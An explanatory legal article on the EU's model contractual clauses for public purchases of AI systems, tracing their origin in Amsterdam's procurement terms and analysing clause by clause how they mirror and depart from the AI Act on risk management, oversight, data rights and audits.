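# The EU's Model Contract Clauses for Public Purchases of AI Systems (MCC-AI)

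## What the clauses are and how they came about

The EU's model contractual clauses for the public procurement of AI (MCC-AI) are terms that a public body can attach to its contract when it buys an AI system from an outside supplier. They address public bodies' dependence on their suppliers. A city or benefits agency that uses an AI system is responsible for how the system affects people, and must be able to explain why it refused an application, correct errors and account for the system in court. But the supplier usually built the system, holds the information about how it works and may be the only party able to change it. Unless the contract requires the supplier to share that information and make those changes, the public body has to rely on the supplier's goodwill.

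Amsterdam faced this problem early. According to the Next Generation Internet initiative's article *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, the city uses algorithms for tasks such as parking control and handling residents' notifications. In *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems*, Prinsen and Naves (2023) called transparency from the supplier "vital" for a city that must itself be transparent to its citizens. Lydia-José Prinsen managed Amsterdam's public technology programme, and Jeroen Naves is a lawyer at the Dutch firm Pels Rijcken who later drafted the European clauses.

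Public procurement is how public bodies buy goods, services and building works. Above certain contract values, EU law requires the buyer to advertise the purchase, treat bidders equally and choose among them by published criteria. The buyer normally issues the contract terms with the tender documents, and EU rules limit how far the parties may change the contract after signing it. A buyer who forgets to ask for documentation or audit rights at the start may therefore struggle to add them later, which is one reason ready-made clauses appeal to buyers.

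### Terms from the AI Act

Much of the wording of the MCC-AI comes from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Like EU product law for machines or toys, the Act places the heaviest duties on whoever puts the product on the market, and many of those duties apply before the first sale.

The strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. *EU Commission opens public discusson on draft guidelines*, by the law firm CMS, summarises the two categories of these systems. The first covers AI systems inside products already subject to EU safety legislation, and the second covers systems for specific uses, listed in Annex III of the AI Act, that can significantly affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Public buyers will mostly meet the Annex III uses, which include access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. For example, a system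 that decides who qualifies for a public benefit is high-risk, while a tool that transcribes council meetings usually is not.

The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Lawyers often explain these terms less exactly as developers and users, as in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A public body that buys a finished system is normally a deployer, but a city that commissions a system and runs it under its own name may be the provider. In the MCC-AI, the public body contracts with the "Supplier", meaning whoever supplies the system under the contract. The Supplier is often the provider but can also be a reseller that did not develop the system.

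Before a provider can put a high-risk AI system on the market, it must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. For most uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the provider does this check itself. Harmonised standards are European technical standards meant to make the task manageable by translating general requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, into concrete tests and procedures. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

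### A schedule to a larger contract

The MCC-AI cannot serve as a contract by themselves. In the European Commission's *MCC-AI-High-Risk* (2025), the version for high-risk systems, the "Agreement" is the whole contract and the clauses are a schedule to it, meaning a binding attachment. The parties also fill in eight forms, Annexes A to H, with details such as a description of the system, its data sets and the required level of accuracy. They record the intended purpose, which is what the buyer wants to use the system for, because most of the supplier's duties depend on it.

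The main contract has to settle several matters that the clauses do not cover. Naves (2023), in *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, listed intellectual property, acceptance, payment, delivery times, applicable law and liability. Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* reports a similar list, with data protection added, from the Commentary, the guidance document that accompanies the 2025 version.

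The MCC-AI do settle some questions of payment and liability. Clause 18 makes the supplier bear the cost of third-party claims over intellectual property or data protection that arise from the public body's use of the system. Clause 21 bars the supplier from charging extra for work the clauses require, unless the parties agree otherwise or another clause provides for payment. But if a faulty system leads an agency to make a year of mistaken payments, nothing in the MCC-AI determines how much of the loss the supplier must cover. Under clause 20, a supplier who fails to repair defects found in an audit is "in default by operation of law", but what the buyer can then claim depends on the main contract and national law.

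The clauses are voluntary. Naves advised buyers to assess case by case whether each section was sufficient and proportionate for the system, and suggested that they might also apply the clauses to simpler, rule-based software. Annex A of the 2025 version still allows this. Once the parties sign, the terms bind them like any others, but signing does not discharge anyone's duties under the AI Act, because the Commission issued the clauses without prejudice to the Act's requirements. The Oregon State Bar's *A resource map eu model clauses for AI procurement*, a guide for company lawyers, therefore overstates the clauses' effect when it calls them the Commission's recommended path to compliance and says that the high-risk version ensures alignment with every requirement.

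The September 2023 text of the clauses named Naves, a private lawyer, as its developer and was marked "not an official EU document". It was a draft for discussion, and nobody could derive rights from it. Although the European Commission presented itself as the creator of the clauses in 2025, their legal weight hardly changed. The Commission still called them a working document that "does not reflect an official position" and left full responsibility with those who use them.

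The MCC-AI differ in legal status from the standard contractual clauses used for data transfers under EU data protection law. The Commission adopted the transfer clauses by formal decision, and a company that signs them unchanged gains a recognised legal basis for sending personal data outside the EU. A public body that signs the MCC-AI gains contractual rights against its supplier but no presumption that it complies with the AI Act.

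### From Amsterdam's terms to the 2025 version

The clauses developed from terms that the City of Amsterdam wrote for buying algorithmic systems. Naves dates these terms to 2018, but NGI says the city began the work with Dutch and international experts in late 2019. *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de GIBIT*, an early Dutch-language draft by the city, was already a supplement that added terms on algorithms to the GIBIT, a set of general IT purchasing conditions for Dutch municipalities.

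Amsterdam's terms were new mainly in how they treated trade secrets. Suppliers often regard source code as confidential, so the city separated the information it needed for accountability from what companies wanted to protect. Every supplier had to provide "procedural transparency", which covered the system's purpose, how the supplier developed it, the data used and the measures taken against bias. Except in open-source purchases, the city would demand "technical transparency", such as access to source code, only for an audit or when it needed the code to explain a decision. "Explainability" meant that the city could tell a citizen which factors had led to a decision and what changes to the input would have led to a different one.

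When the Commission consulted on its AI white paper in 2020, Amsterdam joined Helsinki, the innovation foundation Nesta, the Mozilla Foundation and the AI Now Institute in asking for common European requirements for public purchases of algorithmic systems. The Dutch terms could not be copied unchanged because parts of them made sense only under Dutch law. Naves kept their conditions on data ownership, audits and transparency and took most of the rest from the AI Act, then a Commission proposal under negotiation. Prinsen and Naves presented this as a way for buyers to reduce risks by contract without waiting for the legislation.

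The first public draft, version 0.9.1, appeared in April 2023 in *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of artificial intelligence* (Naves). It was published through the Public Buyers Community, a platform of DG GROW, the Commission department for the internal market and industry. DG CNECT, the department for digital policy, also supported the drafting. Experts then reviewed the draft through Living-in.EU, an EU-funded project that helps public authorities with digital transformation. Living-in.EU invited legal, technical, procurement and ethics experts to two online meetings, on 25 May and 7 June 2023, and more than forty people took part (*Roundtables on Procurement Clauses of AI*). The organisers asked them whether the clauses were practicable and how a contract should deal with vague terms from the AI Act (Public Buyers Community, 2023).

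Participants wanted a clearer division of responsibility for risk management between buyer and supplier. According to Living-in.EU's *Supporting the responsible use of AI in European local authorities*, they also asked how a supplier could ensure transparency for off-the-shelf products, and who is responsible when a system comes from several suppliers. These are practical difficulties for small authorities, which are more likely to buy a standard product than to commission their own.

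Living-in.EU's *New version of Procurement Clauses of AI now available* lists several changes made after the review: separate rules for the data sets of the public body, the supplier and third parties, additional annexes for customised agreements, and some of the amendments that the European Parliament and the Council had by then proposed to the AI Act. It also lists a light version for systems that are not high-risk, although Naves had already referred to one in April. The April text defined the supplier as someone who sold the system "under its own trademark or name", which is close to the Act's definition of a provider. Naves removed those words in September, so that a reseller counts as a supplier too.

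The Community of Practice on the Procurement of AI, a group of public buyers on the same platform, published the high-risk and light versions on 29 September 2023, and translations into all EU languages followed. The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. The updated clauses, headed "Version February 2025", came out with the Commentary on 5 March 2025. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells called the update "really minor" and said it consisted almost solely of tighter cross-references to the Act.

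The European Commission promised translations on *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, its download page for the 2025 version, but in May 2026 the page still offered only English files. A municipality that tenders in Polish or Greek must therefore translate the current text itself or use the 2023 translation, which follows a superseded draft of the Act. There appears to be no newer version. The 2025 update was still the latest edition on the community's news page at the end of May 2026, and the OECD's *MCC-AI-Light* (2026), a policy database entry on the light version that was added that month, also describes the February 2025 text.

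### The delay of the high-risk duties

When the Commission updated the clauses, the duties for the high-risk uses most relevant to public bodies were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and sets the following timetable.

| High-risk AI systems | Original date | Present date |
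|---|---|---|
| Uses in AI Act Annex III, such as public benefits and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety legislation (AI Act Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, a system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. Later units of the same type and model are also exempt. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agency that buys an established product in 2028 could therefore wait two more years for the Act's full protection.

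Other parts of the Act keep their existing dates, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date of application is still 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council said the postponement was needed because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready on time, which would have made compliance significantly more expensive.

This delay makes the clauses more important and extends the period in which they are needed. In the Commentary, as quoted by the Oregon State Bar, the Commission described them as "intended to apply until the AI Act is fully applicable". In March 2025 that meant about seventeen months for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and the delay has almost doubled that period. A public body that orders a benefits system today cannot yet invoke the Act's high-risk requirements, and no authority can fine the supplier for ignoring them. Data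 protection and equality law still apply, but a buyer that wants risk management, technical documentation or human oversight of the kind the Act prescribes must require it in the contract and enforce it alone. The delay makes little difference to the light version of the clauses, since the Act does not impose these requirements on the systems that version covers.

The reasons for the delay may also make suppliers less willing to accept the high-risk version. Parliament and the Council did not want providers to carry these duties before the supporting standards were ready, but a buyer who attaches the clauses now asks a supplier to take on much the same duties by contract. Clause 10 partly allows for missing standards. Where harmonised standards do not cover all the requirements, the supplier must specify the other means it will use. Working those out costs money, and because clause 21 generally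 rules out extra fees, bidders are likely to include the cost in their price.

The contractual duties continue after the statutory ones begin, because clause 9 requires the supplier to keep the system in line with the agreed requirements until the contract ends. A supplier that signs a five-year contract in 2026 for a newly developed benefits system could therefore have similar duties for several years under both the contract, which the customer enforces, and the Act, which public authorities enforce.

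## How the high-risk version turns AI Act duties into contract duties

The high-risk version repeats much of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, often word for word, but makes the supplier owe the duties to the public body. Clauses 2 to 8 set requirements for the system, and clauses 9 to 14 set out what the supplier must do to meet them and assist the public body. The table below pairs the main clauses of the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) with the provisions they follow. For the Act, it uses Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text that includes the July 2026 changes.

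| Clause | AI Act | What the supplier must do | Main difference from the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Article 9 | Run a risk management system | Names the supplier as judge of whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 3 | Article 10 | Use suitable data and check it for bias | Covers only systems trained on data; the Act also covers the test data of other systems |
| 4 | Articles 11 and 13, AI Act Annex IV | Hand over technical documentation and instructions for use | Gives the customer technical documentation that the Act requires for authorities |
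| 5 | Articles 12 and 19 | Build in automatic logs and keep them | Logs kept for the whole contract; the Act's usual minimum is six months |
| 6 | Article 13 | Make the system transparent enough for the buyer to interpret its output | Same test, with specific measures in Annex E |
| 7 | Article 14 | Enable people to monitor, override and stop the system | Omits the Act's two types of oversight measure |
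| 8 | Article 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Required accuracy stands in Annex G; under the Act the provider declares it |
| 10 | Article 17 | Run a documented quality management system | No post-market monitoring and no relief for small suppliers |
| 11 | Article 43, AI Act Annex VI | Assess conformity before delivery | Always a self-assessment; the Act sometimes requires an outside body |
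| 13 | Article 20 | Correct faults and inform the customer | No duty to withdraw, disable or recall the system |

The pairings still hold after the July 2026 amendments, which leave the wording of Articles 9, 12 to 15, 19 and 20 unchanged. But the amendments widen the gap between law and contract for smaller suppliers, because they extend some of the Act's relief for small firms to somewhat larger companies, called "small mid-caps". These firms may use a simplified form for technical documentation and adapt their quality management to their size. Clauses 4 and 10 contain no such relief, so a small supplier could owe its customer fuller documentation than it owes the authorities. Similarly, a system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act now counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but its supplier must still carry out any security measures listed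 in Annex H of the contract.

In a few places the clauses demand more than the Act. Clause 3 requires the supplier's data to reflect the local setting to the extent required by foreseeable misuse, as well as by the intended purpose. When the contract ends, clause 5 requires the supplier to hand over the logs it controls. The Act requires the provider to declare an accuracy level in the instructions for use, but clause 8 lets the buyer require a specific level if Annex G is filled in.

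### Risk management under clause 2

Suppose a city buys a system that ranks benefit applications for manual checks. Before delivery, the supplier must identify and evaluate the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. One such risk is that the system flags applicants of one nationality more often than others. The supplier must also evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, such as caseworkers rejecting every flagged application without reading it.

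The supplier must then remove or reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls where appropriate for those it cannot remove, and give the city adequate information and, if applicable, training. Before delivery, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance. The city can also demand a test in its own environment, which is useful if its applicants differ from those in the supplier's data. Article 9 permits testing in real-world conditions but does not give the customer a right to it.

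The supplier must give the city its record of the risks, measures and tests no later than delivery. During the contract, it must regularly review the risk management process, update the record and send the city each new version without delay. The city must give the supplier any information it reasonably needs, unless that information is confidential. An optional term requires the supplier to leave the city enough information to manage the risks itself if the city keeps using the system after the contract ends.

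The supplier also decides when the system is safe enough. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it. Clause 2.5 gives this decision to the supplier, who has a commercial interest in a favourable answer and would not suffer the consequences that applicants might. In the 2023 draft by Naves, the supplier had to have "reasonably judged" the risk acceptable, but the 2025 text omits "reasonably". A buyer who disagrees can still rely on the testing requirements, and national contract law may hold the supplier to a standard of reasonableness. Restoring "reasonably" or making the city's approval a condition would be safer.

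Clause 2 also leaves out two parts of Article 9. One requires the provider to consider how much technical knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer. The other requires it to consider likely harm to children and other vulnerable groups. The first omission is unfortunate in a document for public buyers, since that part of Article 9 protects customers such as a small municipality with no data scientists.

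Other defects look like drafting errors. Clause 2.10 obliges the supplier to update the documentation "described in article 2.7", but the description is in clause 2.9. Clause 2.4 requires the risks, instead of the measures against them, to "give due consideration" to the other requirements. More seriously, clause 2.2 relies on data from a post-market monitoring system, which a provider uses to collect experience from systems already in use, but no clause obliges the supplier to set one up. Article 17 lists such monitoring among the elements of quality management, but clause 10 copies the list without it. A buyer who wants this monitoring has to add it to the contract.

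### Human oversight under clause 7

Clause 7 concerns what the city's staff must be able to do with the system. Before delivery, the supplier must design it, with suitable interface tools, so that the people assigned to oversee it can:

- understand its capacities and limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
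- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

In the benefits example, a caseworker must be able to override a ranking, and a manager must be able to switch the system off without losing the applications in it. If the parties keep optional clause 7.5, the supplier must also implement the measures listed in Annex F before delivery. At delivery, the instructions for use must describe the oversight measures. Because clause 9 applies these requirements throughout the contract, an update that removed the override function would breach it.

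The clause is less clear on how supplier and buyer divide the work. Clause 7.3 requires oversight through "either one or both of the following types of measures", but no types follow. Article 14 lists two types, which are measures the provider builds into the system and measures the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. A rule that a second caseworker must review every rejection would be the second type. Without the list, the contract leaves open whether the supplier must propose such a rule or the city must come up with it. The 2023 draft at least mentioned training for the public body's employees in this part of the text. In the 2025 version, training appears only in clause 2, and only "if applicable".

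Clause 7.2 also narrows the Act's aim for human oversight by omitting the words "in particular". Under Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks, "in particular" those that persist despite the other requirements, while under the clause it aims only at the risks that persist. The clause also omits a rule relevant to police forces buying systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data. Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

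### Quality management and conformity assessment under clauses 10 and 11

Clause 10 requires the supplier to have a quality management system in place before delivery. This means written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of staff. Clause 11 then requires a conformity assessment, also before delivery, in which the supplier makes three checks:

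1. that its quality management system meets clause 10;
2. that the system meets clauses 2 to 8, judging by the technical documentation;
3. that it designed and developed the system in the way the documentation describes.

The steps come almost unchanged from AI Act Annex VI. One difference is that Annex VI also requires the provider to check its post-market monitoring against the documentation (Springlex, *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, 2024).

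Neither the public body nor any outside expert takes part in this assessment, and clause 11 does not require a report or certificate. The supplier also determines when delivery occurs, because clause 1 defines it as the moment when the supplier informs the public body that the system meets all agreed conditions and is ready for use. A public body that wants a say before the system goes live must therefore write an acceptance procedure into the main contract.

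The clauses share the weakness of self-assessment with the AI Act itself, which relies on it for every use in Annex III except biometrics, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43*. A provider who has applied harmonised standards to a biometric system may choose between internal control, which is self-assessment, and a notified body, an independent assessor designated by the authorities, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*. The German engineering association VDE explains that outside assessment is compulsory where the relevant standards are not available. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment rules for those products.

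For these systems, a supplier could comply fully with clause 11 and still fall short of what the law will require. Even for a benefits system, the assessment checks the product against the contract, not the Act. The Act also requires the provider to sign an EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking, and no clause mentions either.

During the contract, the supplier must repeat the assessment whenever it substantially modifies the system. The 2025 version, like the Act, excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment. A supplier that planned yearly retraining in its initial assessment would not have to reassess the system each year, so the buyer has reason to read the list of planned changes in the technical documentation.

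### Whose intended purpose counts

Article 3 of the Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Clause 1 copies this definition but replaces the provider with the public body.

The change can greatly expand the supplier's duties. For example, an agency might want to buy software made for sorting incoming letters and use it to select benefit claims for fraud investigation. If the agency records that use in the contract and the supplier signs, the supplier must manage the risks of fraud selection, use data suited to it and test for it, even if its brochure mentions only letters.

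The definition of intended purpose is less helpful if the documents conflict. It lists the annex and the supplier's own instructions and sales material among the places that specify the purpose, but sets no order of precedence. It also refers to Annex B, the form for data sets, although the form for the intended purpose is in Annex A. A court would probably recognise the mistake, but a buyer can avoid the argument by correcting the reference and adding that Annex A takes precedence.

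The contract cannot, however, determine who is the provider under the Act. Okoro and Radeljić (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* that an organisation may take on a provider's responsibilities if it puts its own name on a system, substantially modifies it or changes its intended purpose. The agency that turns a letter sorter into a fraud detector could therefore become the provider itself. The amended Article 25 would then require the original provider to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. That duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The contract is especially valuable in that case because it still obliges a supplier who has accepted the new purpose to hand over documentation and manage the risks, although the agency would answer to the authorities.

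Signing the clauses also does not make a reseller the provider. In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Kelly, Zafar and colleagues (2024) criticised the earlier clauses for not distinguishing the obligations of the Act's various actors, and the 2025 version still places every duty on a single "Supplier". A reseller therefore promises that the system "has been" designed in a certain way, although it had no part in the design. Unless the reseller obtains matching promises from the developer, the public body may have a good claim against a company that cannot repair the product.

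### From the authorities to the customer

Under the Act, providers mainly have to prove their compliance to public authorities. They must keep the technical documentation and quality management records available to those authorities for ten years, while the deployer receives the instructions for use. Clause 4 also gives the public body the technical documentation, in enough detail for that body or a third party to assess whether the system complies with the clauses. Under Clause 10, the public body can also get the quality management records on request. A buyer that can understand these documents, or afford to hire someone who can, is better informed than a deployer relying on the Act alone.

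The buyer can also go to court itself, without waiting for the Act's high-risk duties to take effect. For example, a city can sue for breach of contract if the supplier delivers a benefits system without proper testing.

A contract binds only its parties, which matters most when something goes wrong. Clause 13 requires a supplier with reason to think the system does not meet the clauses to correct it immediately and inform the public body. Article 20 of the AI Act requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and to inform its distributors and, where applicable, the other deployers. If the system presents a serious enough risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and notify the market surveillance authorities. Under clause 13 alone, a supplier that discovered discrimination in its ranking software would have to correct it for the city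 that signed the clauses, but would not have to warn a neighbouring city using the same product. It would also not have to take the system out of service during the repair, so the first city would have to decide for itself whether to stop using it.

### Changes since the 2023 draft

Sanchez-Graells called the 2025 update "really minor" and wrote that "nothing has really changed" in the content of the clauses. In clause 8, his example, he found only a new paragraph referring to Article 15. But clause 8 also dropped a requirement from the 2023 text by Naves that the supplier follow "the principle of security by design and by default", which meant building protection in from the start and switching it on as standard. The 2025 version requires only an appropriate level of cybersecurity.

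The most important improvement for buyers is that clauses 10 and 11 are no longer optional. An experienced buyer could have selected them in 2023, but an inexperienced one may well have left them out and received a system without any formal conformity assessment. The new text also extends the check for bias in the data to cover negative effects on fundamental rights.

Other changes weaken the buyer's position. The 2023 clauses required the system to be transparent enough for the public body to "reasonably understand the system's functioning" and to explain its decisions to the people affected. Clause 6 now requires only that the public body can interpret the output and use it appropriately. A caseworker who knows that a score above 80 means "check this application by hand" can interpret the output without knowing that the applicant's address largely determines the score. Clause 14, which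 requires the supplier to help explain individual decisions, is optional.

The clauses also no longer require logging functions to conform to the state of the art. Article 8 of the Act still measures all high-risk requirements against the generally acknowledged state of the art, but no clause repeats that rule. An outdated logging function might therefore satisfy the contract and later fail under the law.

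Most of these losses occurred because the drafters moved the clauses closer to the adopted Act, which lacks the stronger wording. Clause 6 supports Sanchez-Graells's 2023 warning that the clauses would be "a conveyor belt for the shortcomings of the EU AI Act". His later verdict is fair about the practical help buyers received, since the update still left them to work out most of the technical detail in the annexes. But it goes too far as a description of the legal text, because making conformity assessment standard and lowering the transparency test both change what a supplier owes. The lower test matters most to a public body that cannot yet rely on the Act, or that uses the high-risk version for a system the Act does not classify as high-risk, because the contract may then be its main source of information about how the system works.

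## Data, explanation and audit rights, and what the light version keeps

A public body that uses a high-risk AI system has two duties under the AI Act that are hard to perform without the supplier's help. Article 27 requires it to assess, before using most systems listed in Annex III, how that use could affect fundamental rights. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when the public body relies on such a system for a decision that seriously affects them. Clauses 12 and 14 of the model contract oblige the supplier to help with these tasks, but both clauses are optional in the high-risk version.

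### Help with the public body's own duties

Clause 12, a single sentence, requires the supplier to cooperate, on first request, when the public body assesses the system's effects on fundamental rights. The 2023 high-risk draft by Naves had no such clause.

A city that leaves clause 12 out still receives some of what it needs. The supplier's risk record covers fundamental rights, and the technical documentation must include accuracy for particular groups of people and any tests for discriminatory effects. But the supplier can wait to hand these over until delivery, when changing the design is expensive. With clause 12, the city can ask during development whether a benefits ranking would work without the applicant's postcode. Clause 21 makes this help free unless the parties agree otherwise. A supplier that never promised to help can charge for it or refuse.

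The postponement to December 2027 covers most of the chapter that contains Article 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A city that orders a system today and starts using it in 2028 would therefore need the assessment, so it should include clause 12 from the start.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the same postponement might not cover it. According to the online copy of the law in *EU AI Act*, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Clause 14.1, in almost the same terms, requires the supplier to help with such an explanation. Clause 14.2 adds the technical information needed to explain a particular output and lets the public body pass that information to the person affected. Clause 14.3 extends these duties to the source code, the data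 sets and the development method.

In the 2023 version, only the part about source code and data sets was optional. The supplier had to identify the key factors behind a result and the changes to the input that would have produced a different one, as Amsterdam had required in its own terms. A rejected benefit applicant might have learned that the system would not have flagged the application if the declared rent had matched the landlord's records, and so known what to correct or dispute. Under the 2025 wording, it might be enough to say that a risk score played a part and that the agency considered income and household size.

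Sanchez-Graells criticised the 2023 clause for requiring a technical explanation instead of one that makes sense in context. The 2025 wording partly addresses this by covering the whole decision-making procedure, but it drops the most useful detail. The 2023 clause also let the public body use the supplier's information in legal proceedings, while the 2025 clause mentions only informing the people affected. A buyer can restore both points by copying the old sentences into the contract.

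Without clause 14, the public body must still give people an explanation, but the supplier must give the public body only the general documentation and a system whose output it can interpret. Clause 20.1 gives the buyer information about whether the supplier complies with the contract, which may not explain why the system flagged a particular applicant. Optional clause 4.6 allows copies of the documentation only for internal use, so an official might know the answer but have no clear permission to share it. A buyer worried that clause 14 will put off bidders can drop only clause 14.3, the part suppliers are most likely to resist.

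### Rights to the data sets

The Act regulates the quality of data used for high-risk systems but leaves the parties to decide who owns it. Clauses 15 to 17 settle ownership of the public body's, the supplier's and third parties' data sets.

The public body's data sets include data it provides, data the supplier creates or collects under the contract, and any improved versions. If a supplier labels a city's old application files, the labelled files belong to the city. Under clause 15, the supplier may use them only to perform the contract and must destroy them on request, with evidence if the city asks for it. The parties can agree exceptions in Annex B.

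Clause 15 does not mention what a model has learned from the data. A supplier could destroy the application files and keep a model trained on them. The clause leaves unclear whether the supplier could then sell that model to other cities, so a city that objects to such sales should prohibit them in the main contract.

All other data sets belong to the supplier or a third party. Clause 16 gives the public body a non-exclusive right to use them as far as the contract requires, and clause 17 lets it demand a copy in a common file format of its choice. The supplier must hand over the data unless Annex B releases it from that duty, so leaving the annex blank favours the public body. This should make it easier to change suppliers, but only if the contract also includes optional clause 16.3, which lets the public body or another company use the data for further development. Without that clause,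 the public body could receive the training data but have no right to build a replacement system with it.

### Claims by third parties

Clause 18 contains two indemnities, which are promises to cover the other party's losses from claims by outsiders, including supervisory authorities. In 2023 the supplier's indemnity covered only claims about its own and third parties' data sets. The European Commission's 2025 text extends it to infringements of intellectual property, data protection or equivalent rights that result from the public body's use of the system itself. If a city publishes a text generated by the system and an author sues for copyright infringement, the city no longer has to trace the problem to a particular data set to claim the indemnity. But the new text drops the earlier reference to unfair competition.

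In return, the public body covers claims that result from the use of its own data sets. Because these include data the supplier collects under the contract, a city could have to pay if its supplier copied photographs from the internet without permission. The city should limit its indemnity to data it provided itself.

Suppliers also have reason to object, because the indemnity they give has no upper limit and no exception for claims that the public body causes, for example by entering personal data without a legal basis. The indemnity also does not clearly cover a claim that the system discriminated against an applicant, which may be the claim a public body fears most. Discrimination is neither an intellectual property nor a data protection matter, and a court might not accept it as an "equivalent" right.

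### Register, audits and costs

Optional clause 19 allows the public body to publish the technical documentation and instructions for use, for example in a public register of AI systems. The supplier must provide the latest version and help with registration if asked. The technical documentation includes test reports and cybersecurity measures, which a city would rarely want to publish in full. Listing the items to be published would protect both sides and make the clause easier to accept.

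Clause 20, a standard part of the high-risk version, lets the public body inspect the supplier's work, interview its staff and visit its premises, directly or through an independent auditor. The public body can do this once per calendar year or in connection with a substantial modification, so the Oregon State Bar is wrong to describe the audit right as available "at any time during the term". If a city audits a supplier in January and newspapers report discrimination in March, the city can demand information immediately but may have to wait until the next year for another inspection.

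A substantial modification probably allows an extra audit, but changes planned in the initial conformity assessment no longer count as substantial modifications. Retraining that changes how a system treats applicants could therefore have justified an audit under the 2023 text but might not under the current text.

The path from an audit to a default has four steps:

1. The public body, or someone acting for it, writes a report on how far the supplier complies with the contract.
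2. If the public body finds a breach, it sets a reasonable deadline in the report.
3. The supplier must remedy the defects by that deadline.
4. If it does not, it is automatically in default.

The public body may also publish the conclusions of the report, which can put pressure on a supplier that sells to many cities.

A drafting mistake weakens the second step. The duty to remedy defects arises when the supplier breaches its obligations "under this article", meaning clause 20. Read literally, this covers a supplier that refuses to let the auditor in, but not one whose ranking system turns out to be biased. Clause 13 would still require the supplier to correct the bias, but without the deadline and the automatic default. A court might read the words more broadly, but replacing "this article" with "these MCC-AI-High-Risk" would avoid the dispute. The 2023 draft contained the same mistake.

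The public body pays any auditor it hires, whatever the audit finds. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for the supplier's own audit costs, unless the audit reveals a breach. A dispute over this fee does not entitle the supplier to suspend its work. For a small municipality, the auditor's bill may limit the use of clause 20 more than the restriction to one audit a year does.

The audit fee is an exception to clause 21's rule against extra charges. Bidders can estimate the cost of a conformity assessment, but not how many explanations an agency will request under clause 14. An agency that expects thousands of objections a year could state an expected number of explanations in the tender and agree a price for any further requests, which clause 21 allows.

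### A chatbot built on another company's model

The data terms are difficult to apply to a chatbot that answers residents' questions about permits and waste collection. The supplier is often a small company that builds its product on a general-purpose model, which another company has trained on large amounts of text for many different uses. The supplier usually has access to the model but not to its training data.

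The clauses define "Data Sets" as all data sets used to develop the AI system. If Annex A describes the chatbot as a whole, this arguably includes the text used to train the underlying model. The supplier would then have to vouch for the quality of that text under clause 3, license it to the city under clause 16 and hand over a copy under clause 17. It cannot do any of this without the cooperation of the model's developer, which may regard the data as a trade secret and may not own the rights to all of it. The wider indemnity in clause 18 also makes the supplier liable for copyright claims over text it has never seen.

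A drafting note to clause 3 assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data and recommends other arrangements where only the public body holds them. It offers no solution where the model's developer holds the data. Annex C better reflects how companies build such products, since it calls for the supplier to document any pre-trained systems it used and their licences.

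The city can solve much of the problem in Annex B by treating each source of data separately:

| Data | Suggested entry in Annex B |
|---|---|
| The city's web pages and answers to common questions | City's data; supplier may use them only for this contract |
| Residents' conversations with the chatbot | City's data; supplier must destroy them at the end of the contract |
| The supplier's own training and test questions | Supplier's data; handover required |
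| Training data of the general-purpose model | Third-party data; no handover and no right of use |

The entry for conversations matters because the definition covers only data used in development. If the supplier never trains or tests the chatbot on conversations, the rules on ownership and destruction might not apply to them unless Annex B lists them.

Even if handover is refused in Annex B, a footnote there preserves the supplier's duties under clauses 6 and 14. Clause 14.3 includes the data sets among the information needed for explanations, so the parties should exclude the model's training data from that clause as well, and adapt clause 3. In exchange, the city could require the supplier to pass on the documentation it receives from the model's developer and to test the chatbot on real questions in the local language. The city would probably learn more about wrong answers on parking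 permits from these tests than from a copy of the training data.

The city should make these changes before it publishes the tender, because the standard terms may deter careful bidders and lead others to sign a promise they cannot keep.

### What the light version contains

A chatbot that only gives general information will usually not be high-risk, so the city would probably start from the light version. That version has the same data terms as the high-risk version and the same problem with general-purpose models.

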